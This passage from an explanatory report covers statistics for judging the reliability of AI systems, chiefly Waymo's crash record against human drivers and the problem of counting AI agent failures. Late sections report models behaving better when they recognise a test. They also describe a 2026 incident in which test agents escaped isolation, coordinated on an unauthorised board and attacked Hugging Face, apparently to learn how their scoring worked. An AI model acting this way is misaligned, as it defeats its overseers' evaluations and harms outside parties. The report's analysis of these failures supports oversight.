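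Testing the agent on jobs of the required length avoids having to choose a curve. By the earlier formula, 300 jobs without a failure support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the chance of failure per job is at most 1 in 100. The jobs need to be different from one another and drawn from real use, because repeated runs of one job often have the same result.

Because the evidence does not show that the hazard rate falls during a job, the company also needs checks throughout, including before any action that the agent cannot undo. If the rate did fall, a person could watch the agent start the job and then leave.

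Dividing a job into parts helps only if something checks each part. Khanal and colleagues suggest that splitting long tasks could raise DeepSeek V3's success rate from 80% towards the 93% it achieves on short ones. But if each of four parts has a 93% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 75%. If a check caught every failed part and the agent could retry it once, with the same chance of success, the figure would rise to 98%. The benefit would be smaller if the agent tended to fail on the same part again, as GPT-5 did on a third of METR's tasks of around two hours.

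## Does a good record so far show that a system will be safe?

A record of real use has one advantage over a test because nobody has to guess what demands the system will meet. But it covers only the versions people have already used, in the places where they used them. Self-driving cars are among the best-documented AI systems because US companies must report their crashes, and one company, Waymo, also publishes how far its cars have driven.

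### How many miles would be enough?

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are no more deadly than human drivers. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people on US roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If the cars caused no deaths at all, the earlier formula for failure-free tests gives

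n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Even then, cars with half the human death rate would have only a 22% chance of passing.

Kalra and Paddock therefore also consider cars that cause some deaths but fewer than human drivers do. Let H be the human death rate per mile and A the improvement, so that the cars' rate is (1 − A)H. After n miles, the cars should have caused nAH fewer deaths than human drivers would have. This gap has to stand out from chance variation in the number of deaths, which is roughly the square root of the number expected. The miles needed are

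n = (1 − A)H × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (AH))²

where 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence and 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For cars that are 20% safer, the answer is about 11 billion miles, or 518 years for the same hundred cars. For cars that are 5% safer, it is 215 billion miles.

Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so detecting a 20% reduction in injuries takes only 161 million miles of driving. A large improvement also takes fewer miles to detect than a small one. If self-driving cars caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, 580 million miles would give them an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths.

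The human death rate also changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014.

### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares the number of crashes its cars have been in, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect if human drivers had covered the same distance in the same areas.

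| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts here are worked out from Waymo's published differences, and the intervals treat the human crash rate as exactly known.

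The most recent peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. Most of the researchers worked for Waymo. They found that its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, with an interval of 87% to 99%, and did not do significantly worse than human drivers in any of the 11 types of crash examined.

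At that time, there was little evidence on serious injuries. Waymo (2025) announced an 85% reduction but warned that it was based on few events. Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025) shows that there were only two crashes, which were consistent with a reduction of anywhere from about 45% to 98%. Newer data have narrowed that range considerably.

The benefit varies by type of crash. In the data to June 2026, Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes, and careful driving gives a car only limited protection against being hit from behind.

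Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) objects that Waymo's mileage is tiny compared with the three trillion miles Americans drive each year, which limits direct comparison. Waymo replies that precision depends mainly on the size of the smaller sample and the size of the difference. This is correct, because once the human sample is much larger than Waymo's, enlarging it further barely narrows the confidence interval.

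### How the human benchmark is built

The comparison depends on the human crash rate as much as on Waymo's. Waymo starts with police records for passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways because its cars have driven few miles on them, and then makes two main adjustments.

The first adjustment is for unreported crashes. US regulators estimate that people never report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the recorded rate by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by almost half. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The 32% is a national estimate, and reporting may differ between cities. Waymo does not make this adjustment for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

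The second adjustment is for location. Dense city centres have more crashes per mile than suburbs, so Waymo gives more weight to the human crash rate in the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data for human drivers are annual averages.

It also matters whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. A crash between two human drivers involves two human-driven vehicles, but a crash between a Waymo and a human driver involves only one Waymo. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles per million miles with the 1.9 figure would make Waymo look almost twice as bad as it should.

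There may be no suitable benchmark for minor crashes. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2023) could not reach a conclusion when they counted crashes of every severity, including those that only damaged property, because driverless-car companies had to report scrapes that human drivers would ignore.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, has tested the claim differently. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash reports that all driverless-car companies filed between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total.

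They began with 1,692 records, which described 977 separate incidents because several companies often reported the same one. After removing incidents on private property, incidents with the automation switched off and events that were not crashes, they had 736. They judged that 159 of these, or 22%, might have been worth reporting to the police. Of those 159, 64 involved Waymo cars without a driver.

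Teoh and colleagues estimated that, over about 50 million miles, Waymo's crash rate was 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40). For nonfatal injury crashes, it was 0.19 times the human rate (interval 0.11 to 0.32). They relied on their own judgement about what people would report and on mileage figures from Waymo. Even so, their estimate of an 81% reduction in injury crashes is very close to Waymo's 82%.

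The two comparisons agree less well about individual cities. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes of all severities in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, while Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes, 90%, in San Francisco. Much of this disagreement comes from the human benchmarks. Waymo expects human drivers in San Francisco to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, about five times the 1.27 that Teoh and colleagues use. Unreported crashes account for a factor of about 1.5 in that gap. Most of the rest probably comes from Waymo weighting its benchmark towards the busiest streets, whereas Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area.

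### Objections to the comparison

Newer cars explain little of the difference in injury claims between Waymo and human drivers. Some critics say the average human driver is too easy to beat, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars, and they attribute Waymo's results partly to modern automatic braking. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, tested this explanation with insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

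Nobody has a comparable crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive. In an earlier section's invented example, the average driver was 1.8 times as dangerous as a sober, rested one. If that were true, a system with 82% fewer injury crashes than the average driver would still have about 68% fewer than the sober, rested one.

Waymo's cars also often travel empty, so there are fewer people to hurt. In the IIHS data, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. Crashes involving 6 of those 31 cars may have injured someone, compared with 15 of the 33 with passengers. If the empty cars had caused injuries as often as the occupied ones, Waymo's injury crash rate would have been about 0.26 times the human rate instead of 0.19, which is still a large reduction. Waymo adds that airbag crashes, which do not depend on whether anyone is inside, fell by a similar amount.

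According to Infobae, the car safety researcher Philip Koopman argues that such summaries can work as public relations by playing down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. He has a point, because a crash rate leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash. A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance may contribute to a death without appearing in these figures, so that hazard needs a separate requirement and a separate count.

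### What the record shows about deaths

Different researchers, using different methods and benchmarks, have found large reductions in injuries on the kinds of street where Waymo operates. This evidence is strong, but the evidence on deaths is much weaker.

Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it groups them with serious injuries. The three crashes in that category could include deaths.

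Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, a human-driven fleet would average 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles and would have a 33% chance of having none. Having no fatal crashes over that distance is therefore weak evidence that the cars are less deadly than human drivers.

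At the same rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If Waymo had been in none or one, the difference would be statistically significant at the 5% level, but with two it would fall just short. This is a rough guide because the mix of cities has changed, but it suggests that the number of fatal crashes is now worth publishing.

Cars with far fewer serious injuries probably also cause fewer deaths, since similar crashes lead to both. This would be wrong if the software had a rare fault that was nearly always fatal, such as failing to detect a person lying in the road. A fault that killed one person every 100 million miles would add only two or three crashes to the serious-injury total, but it would nearly double the death rate of a car that otherwise caused 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles.

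### When the software, city or weather changes

Waymo combines crashes from all versions of its software. It argues that splitting the record would leave too few crashes in each part, and that recent versions account for most of the miles. It uses a separate safety case to decide whether each new version is ready.

A record that combines several versions of a system can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of injury crashes and drives 5 million miles. It would be in about 7 injury crashes instead of 3 or 4, but the combined rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.69 per million miles. An increase in serious injuries would be even harder to detect. If the new version caused them ten times as often, there would still be a 58% chance of having none in those 5 million miles.

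The strictest response is to start counting again after every update. Waymo (2026) reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, so the fleet drove about 51 million miles in the next three months, or 3.9 million a week. At that pace, a new version would need less than four weeks without a serious-injury crash to show, with 95% confidence, that it causes fewer of them than human drivers do. It would need about eight months without a fatal crash to show the same for deaths, so a company that updated its software every two months would never have enough evidence about deaths for any single version.

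Evidence about earlier versions may still apply after an update, because most updates leave most behaviour unchanged and a company with a long run of safe versions probably has a good process for checking them. Teoh and colleagues compare their 68% reduction with 64% in a 2017 study of Google's cars, Waymo's predecessors, and 55% in a 2024 study. They conclude that the company has maintained its level of safety while its technology and territory changed. This is better evidence than the similarity between Waymo's March and June figures, because those two reports share about 80% of their miles.

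A good record in one city may also not carry over to another. On the IIHS figures, Waymo had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to new places or other companies. Conservative Bayesian inference, described earlier, is one way to give old evidence less weight.

Discounting the old record cannot make up for conditions it didn't cover. Waymo's data include almost no driving on snow, because the five areas get very little. Suppose it expands to a city where 5% of miles are on snow, and its cars crash 20 times as often on snow as on clear roads. Their overall crash rate in that city would be almost twice the clear-road rate, and nobody could have predicted this from the 271 million miles driven in mild weather.

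It therefore makes sense to decide separately for each condition whether earlier evidence still applies. A car's record of crossing dry intersections in Phoenix is relevant to dry intersections in Denver, but driving on ice needs new evidence, collected at first with a trained driver in the car.

Simulation can help assess the risk of deaths. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can repeat this test for each new version. But the method covers only crashes that human drivers have had, so it would not reveal a kind of crash that only the software would cause.

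### Why agents are harder to count

A mile driven by a robotaxi is roughly comparable to a mile driven by a person. AI agents have no similar unit, because one task may be renaming a file and the next reorganising a company's accounts. A failure rate per task is therefore informative only for tasks of a similar kind, done with similar permissions.

Developers also rarely publish how many tasks their agents attempt, so incident counts usually can't be converted into rates. Twenty harmful incidents in a year would be alarming among 10,000 tasks but much less so among 10 billion. Crash counts for driverless cars have the same limitation when mileage is missing. Teoh and colleagues identified 89 crashes by Waymo and 50 by its former competitor Cruise that people might have reported to the police, but only Waymo published adequate mileage, so nobody can tell from these figures which company's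 cars crashed more often. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, but acknowledges that this gives no information about rates.

An agent's failures are also easier to miss than a crash, which leaves damage and often an injured person who complains. If an agent leaves one supplier out of a financial report, the omission may cause a loss months later that nobody traces back to it. In the customer-service tests by Li and colleagues, many failed attempts ended the same way as successful ones.

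Attackers create a further problem because they can trigger a rare fault at will. Very few people try to make a car crash, but someone who finds an instruction that makes an agent leak data can share it. A failure that occurred once in 10 million tasks last year could then happen every hour, even if the agent and its ordinary users had not changed.

### Models that recognise a test

A test predicts later behaviour only if the system behaves the same way outside the test. Being on a test track does not in itself change how a car's braking software behaves, but a language model may behave differently when there are signs that its task is artificial.

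There is good evidence that models can often detect such signs. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could distinguish records of tests from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. This ability also appears to affect behaviour. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that in some safety tests the model wrote that it thought it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more in some of them.

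Testers can greatly underestimate a model's failure rate if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action on 1% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and never takes the action when it does. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the true figure. A run without failures also provides weaker evidence. Normally, 3,000 tasks without a failure would support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If the model recognised 2,400 of them as tests, only the other 600 would provide evidence about real use, and they would support a limit of 1 in 200.

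Adding more tests of the same kind does not correct this bias. Testers can make the tasks more realistic, for example by basing them on records of real use, or they can monitor the model after release. Neither fully solves the problem. The model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so testers cannot be sure how many tests it recognised.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused harm in circumstances their testers had assumed would not arise. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills in an environment that should have been isolated, but between 11 and 13 July some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

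Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

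The incident affects reliability estimates in several ways, first because the agents were not independent. If 1,200 separate runs had produced no attacks, the earlier formula would have supported a limit of 1 in 400 per run. But agents that exchange messages are not separate, and 1,200 of them may provide little more evidence than one group would. Dividing 700 by 1,200 to conclude that each agent has a 58% chance of attacking someone would also be a mistake, because the agents influenced each other and the result was closer to one failure than to 700.

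A second problem is that an estimate of harm from an isolated agent doesn't cover cases where the isolation fails. Suppose testers correctly estimate a 1 in a million chance that an evaluation harms an outsider while the isolation holds. If the isolation fails in 1 of 1,000 evaluations, and 1 in 10 of those failures leads to harm, the overall chance of harm is about 1 in 10,000, or 100 times the testers' estimate.

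For a week after the attack ended, a count of harmful incidents based on what OpenAI knew about its own agents would have left it out. Other failures of the same kind may have gone unnoticed for longer, or never been noticed.

A single incident also gives very little information about how often such attacks occur. Even if OpenAI published the number of comparable evaluations it had run, the upper end of a 95% interval for the rate would be more than 200 times the lower end. The incident does show that such an attack is possible, so a safety argument can no longer assume that agents in a test will stay isolated from each other and from the outside world.

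### What incident reports would need to record

US crash reporting shows which details a useful reporting system needs. The federal government set it up mainly to find defects, and IIHS president David Harkey says in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) that it isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. Teoh and colleagues recommend several changes, including compulsory mileage reports and a standard injury scale. Reports about AI agents would need similar information.

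| Information | For driverless cars | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of use | Miles per month, by place | Tasks or hours per month, by kind of work and permissions |
| Version | Software and hardware | Model, tools, instructions and safeguards |
| Who was in control | Automation, remote operator or driver | Agent alone, or a person approving its actions |
| What counts | Injury, or damage above a set amount | Unauthorised access, lost data or financial loss above a set amount |
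| Severity | The scale police use for injuries | A shared scale for harm to people, money and data |
| Identity of the event | One number for each crash | One number shared by developer, customer and victim |

A report on an incident involving an agent would also need to record whether it happened during a test or in ordinary use, whether someone deliberately provoked it, and how people discovered it.

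The rule for which incidents count must stay the same over time, or analysts must be able to correct for changes. In June 2025, the US government raised the threshold for reporting driverless-car crashes to bring it closer to the one for human drivers. If the new rule had excluded exactly the minor crashes that Teoh and colleagues excluded, the number of reports would have fallen by 78% without any improvement in safety.

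Even a well-designed system for detecting failures will miss some, but comparing the results of two independent methods can help to estimate how many. Suppose customers report 40 harmful errors by an agent and a separate audit of its records finds 60, with 12 errors on both lists. The audit found 12 of the 40 errors that customers reported, or 30%. If it found the same share of all errors, there were about 200 in total, and 112 of them are on neither list. The true number would be higher if both methods tended to find the same obvious errors. Dividing the estimated total by the number of tasks the agent attempted gives a failure rate, if the developer has counted the tasks.
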